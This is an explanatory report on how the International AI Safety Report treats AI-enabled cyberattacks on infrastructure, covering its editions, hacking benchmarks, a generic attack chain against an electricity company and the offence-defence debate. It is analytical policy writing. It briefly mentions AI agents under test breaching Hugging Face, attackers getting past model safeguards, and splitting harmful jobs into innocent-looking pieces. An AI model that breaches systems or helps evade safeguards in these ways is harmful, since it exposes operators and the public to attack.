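# The International AI Safety Report on AI-enabled cyberattacks against critical infrastructure

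## What the International AI Safety Report is and the terms it uses

The International AI Safety Report is a series of publications in which independent researchers summarise for governments the scientific evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it brings and how people might manage them. General-purpose AI means AI, such as the models behind chatbots and coding agents, that can perform a wide variety of tasks. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the project. One risk the report covers is that AI will help people carry out cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure, which means systems such as electricity, water and hospitals whose failure would seriously harm a society.

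The series began with the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, in the United Kingdom, in November 2023, where the countries present agreed to support a shared scientific assessment of advanced AI. The interim version, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), came out in May 2024, in time for the next summit in Seoul, and credits 75 experts. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), followed in January 2025, just before a summit in Paris, and credits 96.

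A year between editions soon looked too long, because significant changes in AI can happen within months and sometimes weeks. *International AI Safety Report First Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) introduced a shorter format, the Key Update, in October 2025. It covered new capabilities and their implications for several risks, including cyber security. A second Key Update, on technical safeguards and risk management, followed in November 2025. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second full edition in February 2026, with guidance from over 100 experts.

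Each full edition considers evidence published before a cut-off date, which was 5 December 2024 for the January 2025 edition and December 2025 for the 2026 edition. Before the January 2025 edition came out, OpenAI announced results in which a model called o3 beat every earlier model on several hard tests of programming and scientific reasoning. Bengio added a chair's note to that edition asking readers to bear in mind that AI had gained capabilities since the writing ended.

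Bengio also co-chairs a separate body with a similar task, the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. It has 40 members and presented its first report in the summer of 2026, an event covered in Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Bengio and colleagues narrowed their 2026 edition to "emerging risks", those arising at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to avoid overlap with that panel. The edition dropped the previous year's sections on bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects but kept the one on cyberattacks.

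### Who writes it and whose views it carries

A team of more than 30 people writes the text under the chair, two lead writers and several chapter leads. Outside specialists read the early drafts. A consolidated draft then goes to an Expert Advisory Panel, nominated by governments and international organisations, and to a group of senior advisers, most of them academics. Companies and civil society groups also read it. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed the 2026 edition. The writers have full discretion over the content and take up the comments they think appropriate. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, shares the secretariat with Mila, a research institute in Quebec, but the British government agreed at the outset that the scientists would be independent.

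The International AI Safety Report sets out what the research supports and where evidence is lacking, but it recommends no policies and leaves the choice of response to governments. According to a disclaimer at the front of the 2026 edition, the text does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any individual contributor or any government that supported the work. (The earlier publications have the same disclaimer without the word "necessarily".) The 2025 edition also states that its contributors disagree on questions "minor and major". So it would be wrong to cite a finding about hacking as agreed by thirty governments, or even as believed by each of a hundred scientists.

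The panel for the first full edition, in January 2025, had nominees from 30 countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The American nominee was Saif M. Khan of the US Department of Commerce, who had also sat on the panel for the interim report. The second full edition, in 2026, lists the other 29 countries but not the United States. The first Key Update, in October 2025, still described a panel of 30 countries.

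According to Bengio, the US government gave feedback on earlier versions of the 2026 edition but declined to sign the final one. The reason is unclear, as the Department of Commerce did not respond to a request for comment. The government may have objected to the content. It may equally have been withdrawing from international commitments in general, since it left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January 2026. Its absence probably has little effect on the text, because panel members only ever offered technical feedback and researchers at Stanford, Harvard, MIT and Berkeley still helped to write it. The loss is political, because the country where most of the leading AI developers are based no longer supports the project.

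### How the writers handle evidence

Much of the project concerns what Bengio calls the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their effects on society takes time to collect. A government that acts early may impose measures that prove useless or harmful, but one that waits for conclusive evidence may act too late to prevent harm. In the January 2025 edition, Bengio uses student cheating as an example of how quickly a risk can emerge. Cheating with AI went from negligible to widespread within a year of capable chatbots becoming available.

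This dilemma applies to infrastructure. It would be unreasonable for a government to wait for many AI-assisted blackouts before acting. But a restriction based on thin evidence could leave a power company less protected than before, because the AI skills that help attackers find flaws also help engineers find and repair them.

Because the field is so young, the writers could not rely only on peer-reviewed work. They looked for signs of quality, such as whether a source describes its methods, admits its limitations and responds to objections in good faith. To flag a possible conflict of interest, they mark AI industry sources with an asterisk in the reference list. In the 2025 edition, these are reports published by a for-profit AI company, and preprints (papers released before peer review) if at least half of their authors work for such companies. In the 2026 edition, the threshold is more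 than half.

The 2026 section on cyberattacks includes a table that assesses how much AI has contributed to four kinds of threat activity, from phishing to the development of attack tools. Of the fourteen sources quoted in the table, eleven have the asterisk, which is easy to overlook. These sources are still useful, because a company that runs an AI model can watch attackers use it, which no university can do. But the company also chooses which cases to publish, and Bengio notes that AI companies often share only limited information about their systems, for commercial and safety reasons.

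### An imagined intrusion at an electricity company

Both full editions describe a cyberattack as a sequence of stages called the attack chain. For example, suppose a group of attackers wants to cut off the power in a city and targets a regional electricity company.

Attackers begin with reconnaissance, which means gathering information about the target, such as who works there, which suppliers it uses, and which of its computers can be reached from the internet. Next they need a way in. One common route is phishing, which means sending a deceptive message that tricks an employee into giving up a password. Another is a vulnerability, a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker can exploit. If no fix exists yet, the flaw is called a zero-day because the developer has had zero days to repair it.

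If the phishing message works, the attackers gain only the limited access of an ordinary employee, so they look for a way to get administrator rights. They use those rights to move through the network from one machine to the next, and they arrange to keep their access if somebody notices the first break-in. Finally, they act on their objective, which might be to copy customer records or to release ransomware, malicious software (malware) that locks an organisation's files until it pays.

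In practice the chain is less orderly. Bengio describes a loop in which attackers explore a system, exploit what they find, learn more and explore again, while trying to avoid detection.

At this point the attackers control the company's email, its billing and perhaps its personnel files, but the city still has power. The company's substations, which change the voltage of electricity and switch lines on and off, depend on industrial control systems, the computers and devices that run physical processes. Getting from the office network to those systems is a separate problem.

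A careful operator keeps the two networks separate and guards the few connections between them. Attackers have to find a connection and get through it, which in effect means repeating the loop against a better-protected target. They then face unfamiliar equipment. Control devices use specialised software and communication protocols, many are decades old, and they may differ from one site to the next, so skills learned on office computers only partly carry over.

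To cause a long blackout rather than a brief fault, attackers need some knowledge of power engineering as well as hacking. Even if they can send a command to a switch, they have to know which lines it serves and how the rest of the grid will respond. Protective equipment may disconnect a line before anything is damaged, and engineers in the control room may notice the problem and send a crew to operate the switches by hand.

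The step is still possible. Bengio cites Stuxnet, malware that disrupted Iran's nuclear facilities by manipulating how their hardware operated. The barrier also needs upkeep, since a forgotten link for remote maintenance or a password that works on both networks can let an attacker through. An attack confined to the office can also interrupt the supply indirectly, if the company no longer trusts its computers and shuts down as a precaution.

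The distance also varies between sectors. A hospital keeps its patient records and appointments on fairly ordinary computers, so ransomware can disrupt care without reaching a specialised device. The claim that AI could help attack critical infrastructure therefore covers very different tasks, and evidence about one may have little bearing on another.

### The terms for AI's part in an attack

Attackers could use AI at any stage of a cyberattack, either for advice or to perform part of the attack. For example, an attacker could ask a chatbot to explain a piece of code, or could have an AI agent carry out several consecutive stages. An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and adapting as it goes, with little or no human oversight.

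When a model runs on its developer's servers, the developer can look for suspicious requests and close the accounts that send them. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the parameters, which are the numbers that determine the model's behaviour. An attacker can then run the model offline, where the developer can't monitor or stop its use, and nobody can recall the downloaded copies.

Researchers cannot measure these abilities by having AI attack a working power company, so they use substitutes. One is the capture-the-flag contest, a set of hacking puzzles first devised for people and now a standard test for AI. Each puzzle tests only one or two skills. A cyber range is more realistic because it is a simulated network where an AI can safely carry out a whole attack. Researchers can use a range to study attacks on substations only if it includes a substation.

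The last term, the offence-defence balance, refers to whether a technology helps attackers or defenders more. In the 2026 glossary, Bengio and colleagues describe a shift towards defenders as one that makes attacks costlier or less consequential. By that definition, the balance can shift even if the number of attacks stays the same.

### How much of the report concerns infrastructure

The International AI Safety Report covers AI-enabled cyberattacks against critical infrastructure only briefly. Each full edition has a section of about seven pages on cyberattacks in general, in which infrastructure is one target among several. Neither has a chapter or section specifically on attacks against infrastructure.

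The January 2025 edition is the more specific of the two. In it, Bengio names power grids as a possible target, uses the phrase "critical national infrastructure", and says that hospitals and electricity substations may be slow to adopt AI-based defences. He also asks for tests on mock-ups of physical infrastructure, because the usual contests and benchmarks leave out much of what a real attack involves.

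Bengio and colleagues list attacks on critical infrastructure in the opening sentence of the 2026 section, alongside data breaches and ransomware, and return to the subject mainly when explaining why critical sectors find AI tools hard to adopt. They quote one source's figure that ransomware attacks on industrial organisations rose by 87% in a year, but they judge that AI has made a limited contribution to such crime. Their glossary defines critical infrastructure broadly, as organisations, facilities or systems of major importance to society, and gives food, energy, transport and public administration as examples. It has no entry for industrial control systems.

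Because of this imbalance, a government reading the series has to infer most of what it learns about power grids or hospitals from findings about hacking in general. The inference is weakest at the point where an attack would move from the office network to the substation.

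## What the report concluded about AI's hacking ability

The International AI Safety Report treats infrastructure as one target among many, so its assessment of the danger to a power grid depends largely on its assessment of AI's general hacking ability. That assessment changed considerably between January 2025 and February 2026, and the test scores behind it are now out of date. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported in December that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest cyber range the UK AI Security Institute has built. The range simulates the IT network of a company with sensitive commercial research, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), so the result applies to office computers rather than substations.

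The wording of the three documents changed as follows.

| | January 2025 | October 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall risk | "growing but currently limited" | AI could make large-scale attacks cheaper and faster | Effect on the scale and severity of attacks "remains uncertain" |
| Use by attackers | Attackers are "beginning to use" AI | State-linked and criminal groups are "actively using" it | "strong evidence" of active use by criminals and states |
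| Skill compared with people | Models "still cannot beat human experts" | Systems "compete with top human teams" in contests | Systems "score highly in cybersecurity competitions" |
| Attacks without human help | No published system had broken into a real network by itself | "significant weaknesses" in carrying out a full attack alone | No reports of a fully autonomous attack |

The judgement about who uses AI became firmer, moving from early experiments to established practice, and changed the most. The judgement about autonomous attacks changed the least. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues no longer called the overall risk "limited", but they did not call it large either. They thought the evidence was not enough to determine how much harm AI adds, because better detection might also explain a rise in recorded attacks.

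### January 2025: good at reading code, poor at hacking

The January 2025 edition described AI's hacking ability as "growing" mainly because of tests of vulnerability discovery, in which a model reads a program's source code and looks for flaws. One benchmark used material from the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest organised by DARPA, the US military's research agency. OpenAI's o1 model found 79% of the flaws, up from 21% for GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released four months earlier.

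The 79% was not a result from the contest itself, since the semifinal took place in August 2024 and o1 came out in September. DARPA (2024) reported that the semifinalists' systems together found 22 of the flaws the organisers had planted and repaired 15 of them.

Bengio also cited Big Sleep, an AI agent from Google, which found a previously unknown, exploitable flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. The discovery led to a repair. In one respect, this was better evidence than a benchmark score, because nobody had planted the flaw and so the agent could not have learned the answer in advance. Even so, Bengio judged that traditional methods of finding flaws were still dominant.

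Scores on hacking puzzles were much lower. On Cybench, a set of tasks from professional capture-the-flag contests, the best score rose from 10% for Claude 3 Opus in March 2024 to 17.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June. In OpenAI's internal tests, scores on high-school-level puzzles rose from 20% to 43%. Models working without guidance failed every task that had taken the best human teams more than 11 minutes.

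In other tests, models did about as well as people who had around 35 minutes per task. The two figures come from different tasks and different people, which probably explains much of the gap between them. Either way, models in 2024 could do work that took a skilled person minutes, while a real intrusion can take weeks.

Bengio gave two reasons why hacking was harder for AI than reading code. An attacker usually can't see the target's source code and has to learn how the system works along the way. Hacking also requires great precision, because one wrong character in a command can make a whole approach fail. Experts still had to supply a lot of specialist knowledge to make AI useful for exploiting a flaw.

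The known uses of AI by state-sponsored groups were modest. The groups had used it to translate technical papers, study publicly known security flaws, and fix errors in scripts, and some had used it to research satellite communication protocols. This help saves an experienced attacker time, but it doesn't give a beginner the skills to attack a power company.

Bengio qualified the word "limited". A footnote in the summary of the cyberattacks section directs readers to his late note about OpenAI's o3, but they have to guess from it how much more hacking ability had improved. He also warned that rapid progress made it difficult to rule out large-scale risks in the near term.

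### October 2025: a confident forecast

The first Key Update cited a forecast from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) that AI would "almost certainly" make cyberattacks more effective and efficient by 2027. In British intelligence assessments, "almost certainly" means a probability of 95–100%.

The high percentage is the probability that AI will make hacking more efficient at all, so even a modest gain would make the forecast correct. It does not measure the chance of an AI-assisted attack on the grid.

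The NCSC also made two predictions more directly about infrastructure. It thought the spread of AI tools was "highly likely" (one step below "almost certainly" on the same scale) to give more states and other groups the means to break into networks. It was almost certain that the growing use of AI within critical infrastructure would give attackers more to exploit. The second prediction is about AI as a target, so it could come true even if no attacker used AI.

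Bengio and colleagues also found in the Key Update that defenders in some cases now had only days between the disclosure of a flaw and its exploitation, and they expected AI to shorten this time further. Once a developer announces a flaw and publishes a fix, attackers can study both and target organisations that have not yet installed the fix. For infrastructure, this may matter more than the discovery of new flaws. An operator that has to test every change before installing it may be unable to act within days, so attackers could use a known flaw without needing a zero-day.

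The International AI Safety Report considered people working with AI to be the main near-term threat, because AI systems still struggled to carry out a full sequence of attacks without guidance.

### February 2026: "strong evidence" of use

The second full edition has firmer evidence about real attackers. By then, AI companies frequently reported attempts to misuse their models, and underground markets sold ready-made AI tools and AI-generated ransomware that require less skill to use. One developer had described an intrusion in which AI did 80–90% of the work. Bengio and colleagues concluded from this that there was "strong evidence" that criminal groups and state-sponsored attackers actively use AI.

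The best test scores had also risen on all four benchmarks that the International AI Safety Report plotted. These benchmarks cover triggering known flaws in real software, solving professional puzzles, exploiting software automatically and analysing how malware behaves. Malware analysis is mainly useful to defenders, so a higher score there does not indicate greater danger.

Progress was still uneven. One AI system placed in the top 3% in picoCTF, a contest for high-school students, but solved no problems in PlaidCTF, a contest for professionals. The gap fits the earlier finding that models did well on standard problems and badly on those requiring long, original work. These results came from one system in 2025, and the results of December 2026 made them outdated as a description of what AI can do.

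The International AI Safety Report found no reports of AI autonomously carrying out a real-world cyberattack from start to finish. Such attacks could have gone unreported, because attackers rarely explain their methods and investigators often can't tell whether AI was involved. The report also drew on laboratory tests in which AI systems issued irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had done and failed to recover from simple errors. These failures made it plausible that attackers still had to step in.

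### Who found 77% of the flaws?

The most quotable number in the 2026 edition is wrong as stated. Bengio and colleagues write in the summary of the cyberattacks section that an AI agent in "one premier cyber competition" found 77% of the flaws in real software and so ranked among the best 5% of more than 400 teams, most of them human. The main text also credits the 77% to one system and identifies the competition as DARPA's. The first Key Update also credits the 77% to one system and adds that it repaired 61%.

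In the final of the AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025, seven teams entered systems that could find and repair flaws without human help, and the organisers scored each system separately. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems found 54 different planted flaws "in total" and repaired 43, so these are the combined results of all seven finalists. The ACTION AI Institute, whose research went into one of the systems, also wrote that the seven had "collectively" found 77% of the planted flaws.

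No single system came close to that. Trail of Bits (2025), the security company that finished second, reported finding 28 vulnerabilities. Even if all 28 were planted, they would be only 44% of the 63 planted flaws. According to *SoK*, a flaw-by-flaw analysis of the competition by Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), no finalist found more than 25 of the 40 flaws planted in C programs or more than 15 of the 23 planted in Java programs. A system that matched the best result in each language would have found only 40 flaws, or 63%.

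The percentage is also out of date. Cybersecurity Dive reported the original count, in which the finalists found 54 of 70 planted flaws (77%) and repaired 43 (61%). DARPA later determined that there had been only 63 planted flaws, which raises those shares to 86% and 68%. The 2026 edition's figure therefore understates the finalists' combined result, even though it overstates the result of any single system.

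The top-5% place among 400 mostly human teams fits a contest described by Petrov and Volkov (2025) in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*. They organised it in March 2025 with Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking exercises. Of the 403 teams that registered, nearly all were human, and the best AI team came 20th. The ranking cannot have come from DARPA's semifinal, because only 42 teams entered and the rules prohibited human involvement while the systems were running.

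Bengio and colleagues seem to have merged the two results while shortening the text for the summary. The error matters because policymakers often read only the summary, and the combined sentence describes an agent that nobody built, which finds most of the flaws in real software and also outperforms nearly all human hackers. The error does not overturn the general conclusion that AI had become good at finding flaws, since both results are impressive by themselves.

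The DARPA result reflects more than the AI models, which were only one part of each system. Nearly all the systems also used fuzzing, a much older technique that feeds a program huge numbers of unusual inputs until one makes it crash. When Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer on the same software, it found 34 of the 63 flaws by itself. It found 30 of the 40 flaws in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java programs.

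The finalists found 22 flaws that the fuzzer missed, 14 of them in Java, and Zhang and colleagues attribute this advantage largely to language models. This count is a better measure of what AI added than either the 77% or the 86% figure. Zhang and colleagues also found that reliability decided much of the ranking. The second- and third-place systems stopped working partway through the roughly 143-hour final, while the winner kept scoring. A system that reliably applied basic techniques would have finished in the top three.

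The contest is relevant to infrastructure because the organisers started from a list of open-source projects important to critical infrastructure and health care. But every system received the source code and ready-made test programs for feeding inputs to the software, while an attacker facing an old control device in a substation may have neither the code nor a spare device to test on. Each team also had $85,000 of computing and $50,000 of credit for AI models. The scoring favoured repairs over discoveries, so the contest tested defence more than attack.

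### Why scores can be too high or too low

Both full editions warn that benchmarks can overstate what AI can do. Many tests use code and puzzles that are already on the internet, often with published solutions. A model may have been trained on them, in which case it partly recalls the answer instead of working it out. The organisers of DARPA's competition tried to avoid this by writing most of the software flaws by hand, modelled on past ones.

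Even a fair test can measure the wrong thing. Bengio and colleagues note that success at analysing source code does not reliably carry over to attacks where the attacker can't see the code. Puzzles that test one skill at a time have a similar limit.

Scores can be too low because they depend heavily on the software around the model, which provides it with tools, results and instructions. Petrov and Volkov give two examples of scores that rose without anyone having to train a better model. Meta first reported a 5% success rate on one type of memory flaw, and researchers at Google reached 100% with straightforward changes to this software. On a set of hacking puzzles, the reported score for GPT-4o was at most 40%, and another team raised it to 92% in five weeks.

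Benchmarks also usually count an attempt that almost works as a failure, but in a real attack, a person with moderate experience could correct the last error and carry on. So a score for AI working alone may be a poor measure of how much the same AI can help a human attacker, which is the case the writers were most worried about.

The contest behind the top-5% figure made AI look better than it was, because 245 of the 403 registered teams solved nothing. Among teams that solved at least one puzzle, the best AI team was only in the top 13%. The organisers had also chosen puzzles that an AI could solve on its own computer, without interacting with another machine. But they underestimated the AI too. They set the difficulty so that their own agent would solve about half of the puzzles, and four of the seven AI agents solved 19 out of 20.

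A week later, Petrov and Volkov entered AI agents in a larger contest with 8,129 human teams. Most of its puzzles did require contact with other machines. The best AI agent solved 20 of 62 and came 859th, still in the top 10%. Another agent, which had come 21st in the first contest, solved only five, because its software was not designed for such contact. Much of the problem was the software around the model, so the score alone could make the model seem a worse hacker than it was.

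For a government, a low score is therefore weak evidence of safety, especially if only one team has run the test. A high score on a source-code test is also weak evidence that AI can shut down a water company. Low scores tend to go out of date more than high ones, because better surrounding software can reveal abilities that a released model already had.

### Nothing further on cyber since February 2026

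The International AI Safety Report has published no new assessment of cyberattacks since its second full edition. The Australian government's page for the report's *Second key update* (2025) was revised in June 2026 and mentions no later update. In September 2026, Bengio commented on a breach of the AI company Hugging Face by AI agents that OpenAI was testing, but he did so for a separate body, in the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026).

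The latest edition predates a large jump in ability. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its Mythos models had unprecedented skill at finding vulnerabilities. NCSC New Zealand's *A new frontier in artificial intelligence* reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities. Anthropic says the model can also turn a zero-day into a working exploit.

Government agencies have since gone further than the report did in February 2026. In June, the security agencies of the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, Canada and New Zealand warned that AI could outpace established cybersecurity practice within months, according to The Straits Times' *AI cybersecurity risks* (2026). In October 2025, Bengio and colleagues had used a forecast by Britain's NCSC of what would happen by 2027. The title of the agency's December 2026 post, *A major step change in AI's offensive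 cyber capability demands a response* (2026), implies that the change has already happened.

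## Whether attackers or infrastructure operators gain more from AI

AI became much better at hacking during 2026, but defenders can use the same skills, so the improvement alone does not show whether attackers or infrastructure operators gain more. In January 2025, Bengio wrote that AI's ultimate effect on the offence-defence balance "remains unclear", and the later publications in the series also leave the question open.

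The contributors also disagree about AI risks more generally. According to the January 2025 edition's key findings, some experts think that risks such as AI-enabled hacking are decades away, while others think that AI could harm whole societies within a few years. The same passage also covers biological attacks, job losses and loss of control over AI, so it doesn't show how opinion divides on hacking alone. In the conclusion of the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues write that contributors differ on how quickly AI will improve, how severe the risks may become and whether current safeguards will be adequate. Neither edition names anyone who dissents on cyberattacks, so individual contributors' views can be found only in their own publications.

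### Why infrastructure could fall behind

The International AI Safety Report's January 2025 edition argues that AI is likely to give attackers the advantage only if it automates tasks that an attack requires but not the corresponding defensive tasks, or if attackers can use cutting-edge AI that some defenders cannot get.

Once someone has found a flaw, an attacker needs a program that exploits it, which AI is increasingly able to write. The operator needs a tested fix and a time when it can safely stop the equipment, and AI does much less to speed those up. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), written by experts convened by the US scientific advisory body, makes the same point about cyber defence in general. AI can reduce the number of steps in an attacker's research and search for flaws, but checking alerts, coordinating teams and installing patches are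 harder to shorten because mistakes can disrupt the systems being defended. The experts therefore expect attackers to gain in the near term, but think defenders could gain in the long term with sustained investment.

Access is unequal partly because small organisations may be unable to afford AI-based defences. Bengio also points to constraints specific to infrastructure, which attackers don't face. Electricity substations have strict criteria for new technology, and their operators are cautious about it for security and regulatory reasons. Hospitals have few security staff and a complicated mix of old networks.

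The operators' caution is reasonable. An attacker can use a tool that fails most of the time, but a defensive AI tool that mistook normal traffic for an attack and disconnected a healthy power line would cause the outage it was supposed to prevent. Bengio and colleagues add in 2026 that there are no standard methods of quality assurance for defensive AI tools, so operators have no accepted way to establish that one is reliable enough.

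*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, a 2025 paper, calls organisations in this position "trailing-edge" and describes them as relying heavily on old software, staffing security poorly and struggling to follow best practice. It argues that the usual debate about the balance between attackers and defenders neglects them. A well-equipped company might one day use AI to prove mathematically that its software has no flaws of a certain kind, but that is little help to an organisation that struggles to install ordinary updates.

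Old software is a problem even for operators that adopt AI. Checking new code with AI before release doesn't protect code already running, much of which no advanced AI tool has examined. Bengio expects a "critical transition period" in which attackers can search this code for flaws while defenders are still repairing it. He cites Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software that became public in 2014. Systems stayed exposed for weeks after a fix was available because administrators were slow to install it. The transition could last much longer for industrial equipment, which operators may keep for decades.

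Obscurity has given unusual equipment some protection, because few attackers would spend months studying a device that only a handful of companies use. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that AI could remove this protection by making it cheap to attack niche and custom systems. So far the evidence is mixed. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What Claude Mythos Reveals About the Future of Cybersecurity*, Anthropic's Mythos is strongest on widely used open-source software and weakest on custom-built, old and industrial systems. The article also cites a warning from the security researchers David Lie and Bruce Schneier that Mythos may succeed on such systems if its user has the specialist knowledge that AI companies lack. A utility's own engineers already have that knowledge, so the warning is also an argument for giving them the model.

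### A flaw that both sides find on the same day

Suppose an attacker and a power company have equally good AI. On the same Monday, both find the same flaw in a device that lets engineers log in to substations from home. (The numbers below are invented.)

The company cannot rewrite the device's software, so it reports the flaw to the manufacturer, which takes 14 days to produce a fix. The company then tests the fix on a spare device and installs it one site at a time, finishing on day 40. Without AI, the attacker would need 10 days to turn the flaw into a working attack, so the company would be exposed for 30 days. If AI cuts the attacker's 10 days to one and changes nothing else, the exposure grows to 39 days, even though the attacker did not find the flaw before the company did.

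Suppose the manufacturer also uses AI and produces the fix in one day. The company then finishes on day 27 and its exposure falls to 26 days, which is less than without any AI. In this example, the company's skill at finding flaws matters less than how much of the 40 days AI can remove. Testing and installation take up most of those days.

The company can also take the simpler step of switching off remote access on Monday and sending engineers to the substations by van until the fix is in place. This makes maintenance slower and more expensive, but it closes the gap immediately. The company can do this only if it knows about the flaw, so finding flaws still matters for defence. A hospital may not have this option if it needs the affected device to treat patients.

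### Why defenders could keep up

Defenders may gain more from AI because they can search their own systems for flaws first, with better access than an attacker has. Bengio and colleagues mention that Google's Big Sleep agent reportedly helped to stop attackers exploiting a flaw in 2025. They also suggest that AI could rewrite old code in safer forms. DARPA funds TRACTOR, a project to translate programs from C, which is prone to memory errors, into Rust, which prevents most of them. Operators would still have to install the rewritten software.

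Defenders' other advantage is that an attack usually takes several steps, and each one gives them a chance to detect it. This matters because, as the first Key Update notes, an attacker needs only one critical flaw, whereas defenders must find and patch every flaw to guarantee security. If an attack has ten steps and defenders have a 10% chance of noticing each, the attacker gets through unnoticed about 35% of the time. If AI raises the chance to 20% per step, that falls to about 11%.

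This calculation overstates the defenders' chances in two ways. It assumes that somebody responds in time, which becomes harder as AI makes attacks faster. It also considers a single target, and an attacker who can try a hundred water companies with little effort may be satisfied with getting into eleven. Still, the argument is stronger for a power grid than for a hospital, because an attacker has to take more steps to reach a substation than to lock patient records.

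*Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, similarly argues that defenders can delay and hinder attackers. By doing so, defenders could gain more from AI than attackers do, provided that AI performs defensive tasks reliably and defenders keep up with the faster discovery of flaws. CSET calls this advantage "far from guaranteed".

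*Certifying Ghosts* (2026) cites some experimental evidence from 23 contests between attacking and defending AI agents. The defenders patched 54.3% of the vulnerabilities, while the attackers gained initial access in 28.3% of cases, a statistically significant difference. But the difference was no longer significant when the defenders also had to keep the system available and prevent every intrusion.

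*Certifying Ghosts* interprets this as an equilibrium. That is too strong, because with only 23 contests, a real advantage for either side could easily go undetected. The stricter criteria are the ones that matter for infrastructure, since a patch that stops a water company's pumps is not a success. More encouragingly, a small model that organisations can run on their own computers matched a leading model's defensive results. An operator that refuses to send data about its network to an AI company could use such a model.

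Broader studies do not identify an overall winner. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists 44 ways AI could affect cyber conflict and finds no single answer. *Tipping the Scales* (2025) argues that the advantage will vary between tools and depend on how people develop and deploy them. This seems right, and it means that AI can help some defenders in a country while leaving others worse off. A large software company with good engineers and automatic updates will probably gain from AI. A small water company probably meets both of Bengio's conditions and is likely to fall further behind attackers, at least for the next few years.

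### What contributors argue under their own names

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that giving defenders powerful AI often shifts the balance in their favour, because they can test their own systems and fix the flaws they find. The essay is by Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor, also at Princeton. Both contributed to the two full editions of the International AI Safety Report, Narayanan as a senior adviser and Kapoor as a member of the writing group.

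Narayanan and Kapoor are sceptical of relying on models to refuse harmful requests. A request for a persuasive email looks the same whether the email is for marketing or phishing. Safeguards in the model will therefore either block useful work or fail to stop an attacker who splits the job into innocent-looking pieces. They would put the main defences where the attack arrives, for example in email filters and operating systems. They also warn that restricting AI could backfire, because if models refuse to look for bugs in critical software, defenders lose a tool, while determined attackers can train their own models.

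Kapoor and Narayanan return to the subject in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, where they argue from history. Fuzzers and similar tools, which anyone can download, have found flaws at superhuman scale for years. Defenders benefited, partly because they had deeper access to the systems they were testing. But Kapoor and Narayanan concede that such changes can be painful. In the early years of the internet, attackers had such an advantage that 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. Kapoor and Narayanan expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be "at real risk" from AI.

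Their wider theory makes the short-term danger to infrastructure look worse. They think AI will change the economy slowly because organisations take a long time to adopt new technology. They acknowledge that an attacker can cause harm without going through that process. A power company can't skip it, so the slow adoption that reassures them about jobs is a reason to worry about the grid. Their optimism depends on governments paying for AI-assisted security testing at hospitals and utilities, and they admit that the US government has done little so far.

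In his chair's note to the January 2025 edition, Bengio wrote that earlier advances in programming ability had produced more evidence of risks such as cyberattacks, but that OpenAI's o3 could also help protect against malicious use. He did not say whether attackers or infrastructure operators would gain more.

### How long can restrictions protect defenders?

If an AI developer blocks all requests about hacking, it also blocks those from a power company's security team. Both full editions treat this as a central dilemma for policymakers. Bengio adds in the January 2025 edition that restricting research on attacks could weaken a country's security if other countries impose no similar limits. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* goes further and argues that defenders must build AI that attacks their own systems so they can predict what real attackers will do.

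AI companies have tried to avoid the dilemma by giving vetted defenders early access. According to *The Defenders Window*, by the consultancy LRQA, Anthropic's Project Glasswing is open to roughly 50 firms and OpenAI's Trusted Access programme to thousands of verified defenders. LRQA also suggests that, for users with the right expertise, publicly available models may be closer to the restricted ones than the publicity implies. If so, the programmes give defenders less of a lead than they appear to.

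Open-weight models limit how long any lead over attackers can last, because attackers can remove a capable model's safeguards once its weights are public. In the second Key Update, Bengio put the gap between the best open-weight and closed models at less than a year. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models trail closed ones by six to seven months in cyber capabilities. Attackers may not have to wait that long, because tests in 2025 showed that sophisticated attackers could get past safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts.

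A six-month lead is useful to a browser maker, which can find a flaw, repair it and send the update to most users automatically. It is much less useful to a utility that installs updates only during planned shutdowns. The utility may still benefit, because a supplier with early access can repair products the utility uses. But if the manufacturer of its control devices lacks early access, the utility may get nothing from the programme before attackers have a comparable model.

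Governments can also cut off defenders' access to AI by accident. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign access to Mythos models, and the company temporarily disabled a version of Mythos, according to Reuters' *'Five Eyes' intelligence alliance warns* (2026). *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) compares a country in this position to a trailing-edge organisation. Its adversaries may have frontier AI while its defenders lose access because of price, lack of infrastructure or another state's export decision. A restriction can therefore create the unequal access that Bengio warned about.

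The two sides largely agree on what restrictions can achieve. The National Academies' experts think that controlled access and export controls on AI chips may give defenders more time but are unlikely to last. Kapoor and Narayanan think they provide a few months at most. They disagree about whether governments should focus on extending that time or on helping operators use it.

### The warnings of 2026

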